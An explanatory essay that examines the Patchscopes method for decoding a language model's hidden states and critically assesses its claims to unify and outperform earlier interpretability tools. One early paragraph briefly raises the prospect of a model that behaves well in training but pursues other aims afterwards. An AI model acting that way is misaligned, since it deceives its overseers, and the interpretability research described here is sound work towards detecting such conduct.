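# Patchscopes and its claim to unify earlier methods of reading a language model's hidden states

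## What Patchscopes does and what it was meant to improve on

Patchscopes is a framework for finding out what information a language model holds at an intermediate point in its computation. It takes a vector of numbers that the model has computed internally and inserts it into a run on a different text, so that the output of that second run expresses the vector's content in words. Asma Ghandeharioun and Avi Caciularu, who share first authorship, introduced the framework in *Patchscopes* (2024) with Adam Pearce, Lucas Dixon and Mor Geva. All five worked at Google Research, and Geva also worked at Tel Aviv University. The paper went online in January 2024 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

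### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token position after one layer is a hidden state. The 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces 120 hidden states for a ten-token prompt, each with 768 numbers.

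Each layer works by addition. It has two components: attention, which brings in information from the states at other positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update (leaving out some rescaling) as

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output.

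A hidden state is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention uses information only from the current token and earlier ones, so in "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at "Wales" can include information from "Diana", but not the reverse. This is why researchers who want to know how a model has interpreted a name usually look at the state at the name's last token.

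Words come back in only at the end. After the last layer the model multiplies the final state h by the unembedding matrix E, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(E h).

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. In normal operation, the model turns only the last layer's states into words. The numbers in earlier layers' states mean little to a person who looks at them one by one. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

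There are still practical reasons to read these states. To answer a question about Diana, Princess of Wales, a model has to associate the name with the princess rather than the Roman goddess. In the interactive explainer *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) ask at what point the model makes this association, if it does at all. If the model gives a wrong date, the answer alone does not show whether it confused the two Dianas or identified the princess and got only the date wrong. In the slides for their ICML talk, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues list similar questions, such as where a model's "beliefs" are located and at which layer a state is "ready".

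The other motive is safety. The paper's abstract mentions verifying that a model's behaviour agrees with human values, and in a variant on Google's website, Pearce and Geva Pipek (2024) add the aim of controlling a model "before it goes awry". Barez and colleagues, who had Geva as a senior advisor, argue the underlying point more fully. They say safety measures applied only to a model's outputs may fail if the model behaves well in training but pursues something else afterwards, so evidence from inside the model would help.

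### The older methods and their faults

Before 2024, researchers had three main kinds of tools for reading a model's hidden states. Vocabulary projection applies the unembedding matrix to a state from an intermediate layer and returns the tokens closest to that state. The logit lens does this directly, while the tuned lens first applies a learned correction. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as sentiment, from hidden states. Interventions change a state in the middle of a run and measure the effect on the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but with "Paris" after the experimenter replaces one of its hidden states with the corresponding state from "The Eiffel Tower is in". Replacing a state in this way is called patching.

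The Patchscopes paper lists four faults in earlier methods: limited expressivity, failure at some layers, the need for training data, and a lack of flexibility. Projection is less accurate in the early layers, where the model is still resolving what its input refers to. Probes need labelled examples and can only output classes from a list fixed in advance. Interventions give something closer to a yes or no answer, for instance on whether the model has identified a person by a given layer. None of these methods gives explanations in sentences. But not every method has all four faults. The logit lens needs no training data, and the paper credits probes with working reasonably well across layers. Its criticism is better understood as saying that no existing method avoided all four faults at once.

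Two of the five Patchscopes authors, Geva and Caciularu, had helped develop vocabulary projection. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), they and their colleagues expressed the output of each feed-forward network as a weighted sum of fixed parameter vectors, projected those vectors onto the vocabulary, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. For one vector in GPT-2, these tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Across the GPT-2 sample, the students linked about 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Each vector took eight and a half minutes to label, and the researchers suspected that the students had missed many patterns because it is hard to see what tokens have in common without any context.

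*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), published the same year, is an interactive tool that uses projection to show the leading tokens at every layer. In its example, GPT-2 processes "The book is for". At layer 4 of 24, the leading tokens are "example", "the", "instance" and "purposes". At layer 20 they include "beginners", "anyone" and "adults", which read as plausible completions of the sentence. The layer 4 tokens are harder to interpret.

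The Patchscopes claim that projection fails in early layers doesn't contradict the feed-forward paper's 2022 finding of interpretable vectors at all layers. The claim is about the hidden states that a particular input produces, while the earlier finding is about the model's fixed parameters.

Caciularu did the feed-forward work as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI during his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University. He became a research scientist at Google in 2023. His main concern is the factual accuracy of language models. On his website, he describes explainability and interpretability as "crucial for building transparent and trustworthy AI systems".

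### How a Patchscope works

With the older tools, a person has to interpret a list of tokens, a class label or a change in the output. Patchscopes gives much of that work to a language model, because such models already write good text and might be able to translate their own states into it. In a post on the Google Research blog, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) say they were encouraged by earlier work that used one language model to explain the neurons of another. They give the example of finding out what a model takes the word "It" to refer to.

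1. Run the model on a source prompt, here "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…", and keep the hidden state of "It" after layer 4.
2. Transform this state if necessary. When the same model does both runs, it can go across unchanged.
3. Run the model on a target prompt, here "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", up to a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the hidden state of "?" at that layer with the state from the source run, and let the computation continue from there.

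The model then writes "Patchscopes".

The target prompt sets up a pattern in which each word appears again after an arrow. If a real word replaced the question mark, a model trained to predict the next token would repeat that word. The patch instead puts the state of "It" at that position, and the remaining layers produce the name from the previous sentence. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun conclude that four layers are enough for the model to connect the pronoun with the name.

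Users of the method have to keep in mind that the repetition prompt alone does not determine which part of a state's content comes out. Another experiment in the paper uses the same prompt to recover the source model's guess at the next token, which after "It" would be something like "helps" rather than "Patchscopes". A state may well carry both the referent and the next-token guess. Hussein and colleagues observe that states shift towards next-token prediction in the later layers, which fits with an early state yielding the referent.

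Other target prompts are more specific. "The official currency of x", with the state of a country's name patched over "x", is meant to elicit one attribute. A list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", followed by a bare "x", is meant to elicit a description of whatever the state represents. In an example from the ICML slides, a state from layer 3 of a run on "Cape Town is located in the country of" is patched into "Tell me a story about X". The model, Vicuna-13B, produces a story about a young girl named Nandi who lives in Cape Town. When the same state is patched into "The latitude and longitude of X", the model continues with "South Africa" and coordinates of roughly 28.6 degrees south and 19.2 degrees east. The country is right, but the coordinates are nearly 600 kilometres from Cape Town, which lies near 34 degrees south. The source prompt does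 not mention Nandi. Free text can contain much more than a label can, and some of it will come from the run that does the decoding.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places Patchscopes in a growing family of methods for translating hidden states into language. The family also includes SelfIE, a similar method from the same year as Patchscopes. Neither needs additional training, while later methods such as LatentQA train a model specifically for the task.

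### The notation

In Hussein and colleagues' formal version, four choices (S, i, M, ℓ) determine the hidden state being inspected, and five more (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*) determine what happens to it. A Patchscope is one particular combination of those five choices.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the "It" example |
|---|---|---|
| S | source prompt | "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" |
| i | source position | the token "It" |
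| M | source model | the model under inspection |
| ℓ | source layer | 4 |
| T | target prompt | "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" |
| i* | target position | the token "?" |
| f | mapping function | identity (no change) |
| M* | target model | the same model |
| ℓ* | target layer | 4, if one follows the paper's usual setting for this prompt, ℓ* = ℓ |

Write h for the state at position i and layer ℓ of the source run, and h̄ for the state at position i* and layer ℓ* of the target run. The whole intervention is then

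h̄ ← f(h),

which means that f(h) replaces h̄ and everything computed after layer ℓ* proceeds from the replacement. The states of the placeholder below layer ℓ* stay as they were. This can cause trouble when the model goes on to write several words, because attention at later positions can still pick up the leftover "x" or "?". The authors call this placeholder contamination.

The mapping function f matters most when M and M* are different models. Their hidden states may then have different lengths, d and d*, and f has to turn a vector of d numbers into one of d* numbers. The experiments with two models of the same family used a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). Patchscopes needs no training data within a single model, but this variant does because the map has to be learned.

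Nobody has a general recipe for the remaining choices. As rules of thumb, Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with the same layer for source and target, trying an earlier target layer for open-ended descriptions, and putting the placeholder late in the prompt. For more complicated questions, they expect that users may have to test many configurations to find one that works. This takes more work and also gives users some freedom to keep looking until the output seems sensible.

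### The two claims

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first claim that Patchscopes unifies many earlier methods, both those that project states onto the vocabulary and those that intervene on the computation. They hold that each is an instance of the procedure just described, with particular values for the symbols in the table. Probing is not among these methods. The paper compares its results with those of probes but gives no configuration that would reproduce a probe. However, Hussein and colleagues' explainer, which shares two authors with the paper, includes probing classifiers in the prior work that Patchscopes "improves and unifies". Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not count the notation itself as a contribution. They value it because it connects methods that would otherwise look unrelated and makes untried combinations of settings easy to see.

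The paper's second claim is that some of those untried combinations, the ones that decode a hidden state into free text, overcome the older methods' faults. They should work in earlier layers than projection does, avoid the need for the training data and fixed classes that probes require, and describe more fully what a state contains.

Either claim could hold without the other. One can check the first largely on paper, by seeing whether some choice of T, i*, f, M* and ℓ* gives the same computation as an older method. Checking the second requires experiments that show both that the text is accurate and that its content came from the patched state.

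## Which earlier methods fit the framework, and why probing does not

The claim of unification rests mainly on a table in the appendix of the Patchscopes paper. For each earlier method except probing, the authors list the target layer, mapping function and target prompt that should reproduce it. Comparing these entries with the papers that introduced the methods shows that the projection methods fit the framework well, but some of the interventions fit only loosely.

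### Projection onto the vocabulary

Caciularu and Ghandeharioun and their co-authors cover all the projection methods with one formula. For a hidden state h from layer ℓ,

p = softmax(W_U f(h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix (E in the earlier formula). Because a model normally applies W_U only to states from its last layer, L*, projecting an earlier state is the same as patching f(h) into the last layer (ℓ* = L*) and letting the model finish. The methods differ in their choice of f.

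The logit lens, which dates from 2020, leaves h unchanged. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this skips. The model's actual scores are

W_U · norm(h + u₁ + … + u_k),

where u₁ to u_k are the contributions of the k layers after ℓ, and norm is a final rescaling. The logit lens sets all k contributions to zero. This distorts the result if the later layers add much the same large vector to every state, because the unembedding matrix then expects that vector to be there. Layers may also represent the same feature in different ways, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

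The choice of f can change which token comes out as most likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, ignoring the final rescaling. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". For h = (1, 2), the identity map gives scores of 1, 2 and −3, which softmax turns into about 0.27 for "Paris", 0.73 for "Rome" and almost nothing for "the". But if this layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer, the right map swaps them, so f(h) = (2, 1) and "Paris" gets 0.73. We can't tell from h alone which map is correct.

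The tuned lens learns the map f(h) = Ah + b from data, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. Belrose and colleagues start from the identity and adjust A and b to bring the projected distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. The vector b can approximate what the later layers add on average, and A can correct for drift. In the invented example, A would swap the coordinates.

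*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fits a similar map differently. It takes the hidden states at a random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, at layer ℓ and at a later layer, and chooses the matrix A that minimises the summed squared distance between A h and the later state. These maps have no constant term, so the main text of the Patchscopes paper is correct to call them linear, but the appendix lists them as affine, which would include one. The Patchscopes paper's own experiments use a hybrid that it calls "tuned lens". This hybrid has the constant term, but the paper fits it to hidden states by regression, as *Jump to Conclusions* does, and not to the model's output distribution.

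The LRE attribute lens uses f to ask a particular question. (LRE stands for linear relational embedding.) Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, start with a relation such as "plays the instrument". When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a last-layer state o from the state s at the end of the name. This computation, o = F(s), is highly nonlinear, but near any given s₀ one can approximate it by a straight line:

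F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues average J and the constant term over eight examples of the relation to get a matrix W and a vector b. They found that W underestimates how strongly o responds to s, so they multiply it by a factor β greater than 1. The result is f(h) = βWh + b. Applied to GPT-J's states for "Bill Bradley was a", the map for "plays sport" and the map for "attended university" bring out different facts about the same man, a former basketball player who studied at Princeton.

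With all four methods, the target prompt has no influence on the projected distribution. A prompt can affect a patched position only through attention, and there is no attention after the last layer, where these methods patch. Only the rescaling and the multiplication by W_U remain, and both work on f(h) alone. The Patchscopes paper makes this point in its appendix and mostly leaves the prompt blank for methods with ℓ* = L*. It lists T = S for the attribute lens, although by the same argument the prompt is irrelevant there too. Prompts matter for that method earlier, when the researchers compute W and b.

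This argument has two limits. First, it does not hold for a variant of the logit lens, described by Belrose and colleagues, that keeps the model's last layer. The target layer is then L* − 1, and the remaining attention step can use the rest of the prompt. Second, the argument covers only the first output token. The patched state lies above every attention layer, so later positions cannot attend to it, and the model computes the next token from the prompt and the token just produced.

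This second limit casts doubt on another row of the table. Merullo and colleagues generated captions by mapping an image model's states into a language model, and the appendix lists the language model's last layer as the target. If that is literally true, the image could directly determine only the first word of its caption, so an earlier target layer would make more sense.

### Patching into the middle of a run

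With an earlier target layer, the remaining layers process the patched state together with the target prompt. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) use this in *Future Lens* to test whether a single state contains information about several coming tokens. In their example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copy the state of "in" at some layer and write it over the state of the last token of an unrelated prompt, "Tell me something about", at the same layer. If the model now continues with "New York City", the state contained information about more than the next token. In another version, they replace the readable prompt with a soft prompt, which consists of ten vectors trained for each layer so that the continuation matches the original one.

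Both versions transfer the state unchanged, so the correct setting is ℓ* = ℓ with f as the identity. The appendix lists a linear f instead. Pal and colleagues did train linear maps, for instance from a state to the last-layer state one or more tokens later, but in separate experiments that used no target prompt. The table combines the linear maps and the target prompt into one method that Pal and colleagues never ran. It also marks Future Lens as needing training data to learn its mappings, but the version with a fixed prompt needs none. That version is a Patchscope, and it appeared in November 2023, two months before the Patchscopes paper. Patchscopes describes Future Lens as contemporary work.

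Causal tracing serves another purpose. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which states matter most when a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They run the model three times:

1. On the clean prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", they record all hidden states.
2. They run the prompt again with random Gaussian noise added to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
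3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one clean state, at its original position and layer.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered an average of 8.7 points.

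The third run fits the Patchscopes notation closely. The source is the clean prompt, the target is the same prompt with noise, the patched state stays at the same layer, and f is the identity. The appendix's formula for the target, T = S + ε, is a little loose, because the target is defined as a sequence of tokens and here the noise is added to the vectors of some of those tokens. Meng and colleagues also restored the output of the attention or feed-forward component alone. Those experiments patch part of what a layer adds to the state, but the definition of a Patchscope covers only whole states.

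Attention knockout is the hardest of the interventions to fit into the framework. The Patchscopes appendix describes it as setting f = 0 at several layers, with the source prompt as target, which would replace hidden states with zero vectors. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) instead change the attention scores. Each position has a score for every position it can read, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they set the scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They do this in every attention head across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), then measure how far the probability of "Apple" falls.

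Blocking the last position's attention to "Beats Music" closes only that direct route. The states of "Beats Music" stay in place, and the other positions can still read them. Suppose, ignoring bias terms and rescaling, that the last position has a score of 0 for each of three tokens, so each gets a weight of one third. Blocking one token changes the weights to 0, ½ and ½. If that token's state is replaced with a zero vector instead, its score is still 0 and it keeps its weight of one third, but it contributes nothing. The replacement also affects every other position that reads the token.

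In another experiment in the same paper, Geva and colleagues do zero out what attention or the feed-forward network adds to the subject's last position over ten layers. This is closer to f = 0, but the state carried over from the layer below again survives. Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, so the appendix entry is more likely shorthand than a misunderstanding.

The same row cites two other works. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. The researchers found that replacing components' activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they used average activations over a set of reference texts instead. In the notation, f would be a constant other than zero. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automate the search for the connections between a model's components that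 produce a behaviour. These connections are again not hidden states. For one behaviour in GPT-2 small, their algorithm selected 68 of 32,000 connections.

The entry "several layers" also goes beyond the definition, which allows only one target layer and one target position. In its conclusion, the Patchscopes paper lists patching at several layers or tokens at once as a direction for future work.

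### What the settings do not specify

Even when a setting reproduces an intervention exactly, it doesn't specify what the researcher measures afterwards. The table below lists the settings from the appendix and adds what the researcher measures for each.

| Method | Target layer | Mapping function f | Target prompt | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | last | identity | irrelevant | probabilities of the next token |
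| Tuned lens | last | affine | irrelevant | probabilities of the next token |
| Linear shortcuts | last | affine (linear in the original) | irrelevant | agreement with the model's final prediction |
| LRE attribute lens | last | linear, built from a relation | source prompt | probabilities of the attribute's first token |
| Future Lens | same as source | linear (identity in the original) | fixed or learned | agreement with several later tokens |
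| Causal tracing | same as source | identity | source prompt plus noise | recovered probability of the correct answer |
| Attention knockout | several | zero | source prompt | fall in the probability of the answer |
| Linear probe | none given | none given | none given | accuracy on labelled examples |

Causal tracing measures the difference between two noisy runs, one with a patch and one without. The five settings specify the patch, but not that the unpatched run is the baseline.

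The missing column matters because two methods with nearly the same setting can support different kinds of conclusion. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a feature, such as a person's profession, can be read from a hidden state and whether the model uses it to produce its output. Causal tracing and attention knockout are attempts to test use. The lenses test whether a feature can be read, and so do the Patchscopes that produce text, since their output comes from a run that the source model never performed on its own.

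### Why a linear probe is not a Patchscope

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects hidden states, labels each one with the property of interest, and trains a matrix W and a vector b so that the scores

z = Wh + b

are highest for the correct label. With K possible labels, W has K rows. The researcher then counts how often the highest score picks the right label for states that were not part of the training. The choice of labels can decide the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

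Probing does not involve a second run of a language model, so it has no target prompt, no position to overwrite and no later layer to continue from. Its entry in the appendix is therefore "N/A", and Caciularu, Ghandeharioun and their co-authors leave that row of the configuration table blank in the slides for their ICML talk. Hussein and colleagues' explainer still counts probes among the unified methods, perhaps partly because of the paper's layout. The main text has a shorter version of the table, and its caption says many prior methods "can be viewed as Patchscopes". This version lists probing among them but omits the column of settings that would show the exception.

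Saving the broader claim by treating the classifier as the target model M*, with the patched state as input and a label as output, would stretch the definition too far. The definition describes M* as a model with layers that processes a sequence of tokens, so the target prompt, target position and target layer would have no real function. The classifier would also need labelled training data for each property, which is the paper's own objection to probes. Finally, anything that takes a hidden state as input would count as a Patchscope, so calling a method one would no longer be informative.

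The mapping function can also contain a probe. For example, suppose a probe has the two labels "Paris" and "Rome" from the invented vocabulary above. If f(h) = Wh + b and the target layer is the last, the scores of these two tokens are exactly the probe's two scores. The same construction works in a real model for any set of labels whose tokens have linearly independent rows in W_U, if we ignore the final rescaling and compare only those tokens. The formal definition permits this because it allows f to be a map learned for a specific task, or something more complex.

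The tuned lens is close to being a probe, and Belrose and colleagues call it one. However, they train it to reproduce the model's own predictions, and it reuses the model's unembedding matrix, whereas an ordinary probe learns labels supplied by a researcher and has its own output matrix. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a new matrix to go directly from a hidden state to scores for all 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, which makes it a linear probe with the tokens as labels. So "N/A" is the right entry for probing, because the idea behind Patchscopes is that a language model should do the decoding, although the five symbols alone don't include that requirement.

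### What the unification amounts to

Part of the unification was already known. Hernandez and colleagues point out that replacing the relation's map with the identity turns their attribute lens into the logit lens, and Yom Din and colleagues use the identity map as the baseline for their shortcuts. The Patchscopes paper adds a link between these projections and the interventions. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and their co-authors illustrate this link with the logit lens and attention knockout, an unfortunate choice because knockout fits the framework poorly. Future Lens and causal tracing would have been better examples, since both move a hidden state from one run into another.

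Patchscopes claims no credit for the notation itself, so it is fairer to judge the notation by what it helped find, and by that standard it does better. Written as a Patchscope, the logit lens has a target layer fixed at L*, and an obvious change is to try an earlier layer, ℓ. The prompt then begins to matter, and the model's remaining layers can do the translation that the tuned lens has to learn. Adding a prompt that encourages repetition gives the "cat->cat" Patchscope. The notation also shows that the map f and the target prompt T can do the same job. The attribute lens uses a specially built map to find a country's currency, while a Patchscope can use the prompt "The official currency of x". Finally, most earlier work on patching used one model and one prompt, so combinations with a different target model or a different prompt are largely unexplored.

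The new Patchscopes differ less from older work than the appendix suggests. Future Lens with a fixed prompt already patched an unchanged hidden state into the same layer (ℓ* = ℓ) of a target prompt unrelated to the source. The repetition Patchscope differs only in the wording of the prompt and in which tokens researchers examine. But Pal and colleagues were looking for upcoming tokens and did not propose varying the prompt to extract different information from a state.

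The notation has also proved useful for describing new experiments. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied whether harmful content remains in the hidden states of a chat model that refuses a request. They used the five symbols to describe two different procedures on Llama 2 13B. In one, they sent the state at the last position from an intermediate layer straight to the final layer, unchanged, with the same prompt as source and target. This amounts to a logit lens for the first token of the answer, after which the model continues writing from the prompt. In the other, they patched states into layer 13 at the position of a placeholder, "[X]", and had the model describe how it interpreted the request. The symbols specify both patches but not the scoring, which the paper describes separately. Another language model judged whether each response began to answer the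 request or showed a willingness to do so.

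## The evidence that decoding into text beats projection and probes

Describing a new combination of settings with the five symbols does not show that it works, so Caciularu, Ghandeharioun and their co-authors tested the second claim with experiments. They compared Patchscopes with projection on predicting the next token, and with probes on extracting attributes. A third experiment, on how a model works out whom a name refers to, had no older method for comparison.

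### Predicting the next token

The first experiment measures how well each method predicts the model's final output token from an intermediate hidden state. The researchers used Llama 2 and Vicuna (13 billion parameters each), Pythia (12 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut each off at a random point. They used 10,000 samples to fit the tuned-lens baseline and 2,000 to evaluate all the methods. The Patchscope used the repetition prompt with ℓ* = ℓ.

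The comparison used two scores, precision@1 and surprisal. Precision@1 is the share of samples on which the method's top token is also the model's final top token. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the model's final distribution gives to the method's top token, so lower is better. If the model's final probabilities are 0.6 for "Rome" and 0.3 for "Paris", a method that picks "Paris" scores 0 for precision on that sample, but its surprisal is 1.2, compared with 0.5 for "Rome" and 4.6 for a token with a probability of 0.01.

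From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope beat the logit lens and the tuned-lens baseline in all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. This is presumably a relative gain, close to a doubling, since 98 percentage points would mean going from almost no correct answers to almost all. Five random sets of words in the repetition prompt gave similar results in Llama 2, especially in the upper layers. A prompt with no repetitions, only padding and a single token, did worse overall.

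In the first ten layers, every method did badly. The Patchscope only matched the logit lens, and the tuned-lens baseline was slightly better than both. Ten layers are a quarter of Llama 2 and more than a third of GPT-J, so this is not a small exception. The test does not support the claim that Patchscopes fixes projection's failure in early layers, although a table caption in the Patchscopes paper describes the new configurations in general as more robust across layers. The paper says low scores are expected here because the model is still combining information from the context. That is reasonable, but it also applies to the logit lens, since no method should find the next token in an early state that does not yet contain it.

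The tuned-lens baseline is also weaker than the original. The Patchscopes researchers fitted it to hidden states by least squares, while Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs to the model's output distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Least squares penalises an error by its size in the hidden state rather than by its effect on the predicted tokens. Size and effect can differ a lot because hidden states often have a few dimensions with very high variance, and least squares gives priority to fitting those dimensions whether or not they matter for the next token.

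The Patchscopes baseline was also trained on far less data. It had 10,000 pairs of states, while Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens (250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each). A hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers, so the regression estimated 5,121 coefficients for each output number from 10,000 examples. Under textbook assumptions, its squared error on new examples would be about twice that of the best possible affine map. None of this affects the comparison with the logit lens, but the experiment doesn't show whether the Patchscope would beat a tuned lens trained in the original way.

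The Patchscope also uses more computation than the tuned lens, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. A state from layer 20 of 40 passes through the remaining 20 layers before the output, while the tuned lens applies one matrix. The extra computation is intended, but it means the result shows what the rest of the model can recover from a state, which may be more than a linear map can read from it.

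### Extracting attributes

To compare Patchscopes with probes, the researchers used GPT-J and facts compiled by Hernandez and colleagues. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city of" and "New York City". For each subject, they sampled five Wikipedia passages and cut them to at most 20 tokens. They patched the state at the subject's last token into a prompt such as "The largest city in x". The baseline was a separate logistic regression probe for each layer. Twelve tasks had at least 15 datapoints each, with 1,453 in all.

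| Task | Probe accuracy (%) | Patchscope accuracy (%) | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | yes |
| Country currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | yes |
| Fruit outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | yes |
| Substance phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | yes |
| Star constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | no |
| Plays professional sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | no |
| Object superclass | 65.6 | 54.8 | yes, for the probe |

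These figures are averages over all source layers. Across the twelve tasks, the Patchscope was significantly better on six and significantly worse on one, object superclass. (The appendix gives slightly different numbers for that task, 55.7% against 68.9%, with the same outcome.)

The comparison favoured the Patchscope. A probe makes one prediction per layer, which is correct only if the right answer has the highest probability. The Patchscope counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, and GPT-J has 28 layers. If each target layer had an independent 5% chance of producing the right word by luck, 76% of the examples would count as correct. In practice neighbouring layers tend to produce similar text, so the effect is smaller, but the averages in the table don't show how large it is. The researchers could have avoided this problem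 by using separate examples to choose one target layer, then scoring only that layer.

The selection of examples also favours the Patchscope. The researchers kept a fact only if GPT-J produced the object in the 20 tokens after a prompt containing the subject's name. This reasonably excludes facts the model doesn't know, but the filter uses the same kind of prompt and the same scoring rule as the Patchscope. That procedure therefore succeeds on every remaining example when the prompt contains the subject's name instead of a patched hidden state.

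The probes had too little training data. Six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 datapoints, and three-fold cross-validation left only two thirds of those for training. A bigger handicap was that the probes could only choose from labels in their training examples. Most companies don't share a chief executive with another company, so the correct name for a new company will usually be missing from that list. On seven further tasks, including capitals and largest cities, the probe scored exactly zero, while the Patchscope reached 62% on capitals. The paper reports these tasks in the appendix and leaves them out of its main count.

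This is a practical advantage for Patchscopes, which needs no list of labels. It is weaker evidence about what a hidden state contains, because a probe trained on several examples of each label might have done much better. The tasks with few possible labels, such as substance phase and fruit colour, are fairer to the probe in this respect, but they are also where the generous scoring helps the Patchscope most, because a short text can easily mention a common colour by chance. A text is much less likely to name a country's currency by chance, so the 51% on that task is better evidence that the Patchscope works, even though the comparison with the probe is poor.

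As a control for probing studies, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. A similar control for Patchscopes would be to patch in the hidden state of an unrelated subject and count how often the model still gives the right answer for the original subject.

The significance tests appear to treat GPT-J's layers as independent observations. The appendix describes a paired t-test on accuracy per layer "in a 40-layer model", but GPT-J has 28 layers, and the reported t-statistics and p-values fit a sample of 26 or 27 pairs. The layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the state below it and every layer's accuracy comes from the same examples. If the layers contained only as much information as five independent measurements, the t-statistic for country currency would fall from 20.3 to about 8.7, with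 a p-value near 0.001, which still passes the paper's corrected threshold of 0.004. The t-statistic for object superclass would shrink from −5.25 to about −2.3, and the probe's one significant win would no longer be significant. The large differences are therefore probably not noise across layers, but the tiny p-values exaggerate how certain they are, and we can learn little from them about how the results would change with other countries or companies.

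The breakdown by source layer supports the claim about early layers better than the next-token test does. The Patchscope was consistently ahead in early layers and level or ahead in middle layers. Almost all its losses came in late layers, which the authors attribute to the shift towards next-token prediction in late states. They also note that success in an early layer doesn't require the attribute to be explicitly present in the state, as long as the model's later computation can derive it from what is there.

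### Describing names layer by layer

The third experiment comes closest to what only free text can do. The researchers gave Vicuna 13B a name as the source prompt and patched the state at its last token into a list of names with short descriptions, ending in "x". The source and target layers were the same. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model wrote:

| Layer | Generated description | The authors' reading |
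|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort | Princess of Wales, unspecific |
| 5 | a title of the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales, unspecific |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and first husband | Diana, Princess of Wales |

Information from the earlier words seems to reach the last token gradually. The right-hand column involves some judgement, though, because the description at layer 4 fits "queen" better than "princess". In the paper's twelve examples from Vicuna and Pythia, a description of the right person or thing first appears between layers 2 and 6. Before that, the text often completes the last word in a familiar way. "Will Smith" first yields the Smithsonian in Vicuna and the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia, and "Dwayne Johnson" yields Johnson & Johnson.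 A cautious interpretation is that the state contains little more than the last word at this point and the decoding run adds a common continuation.

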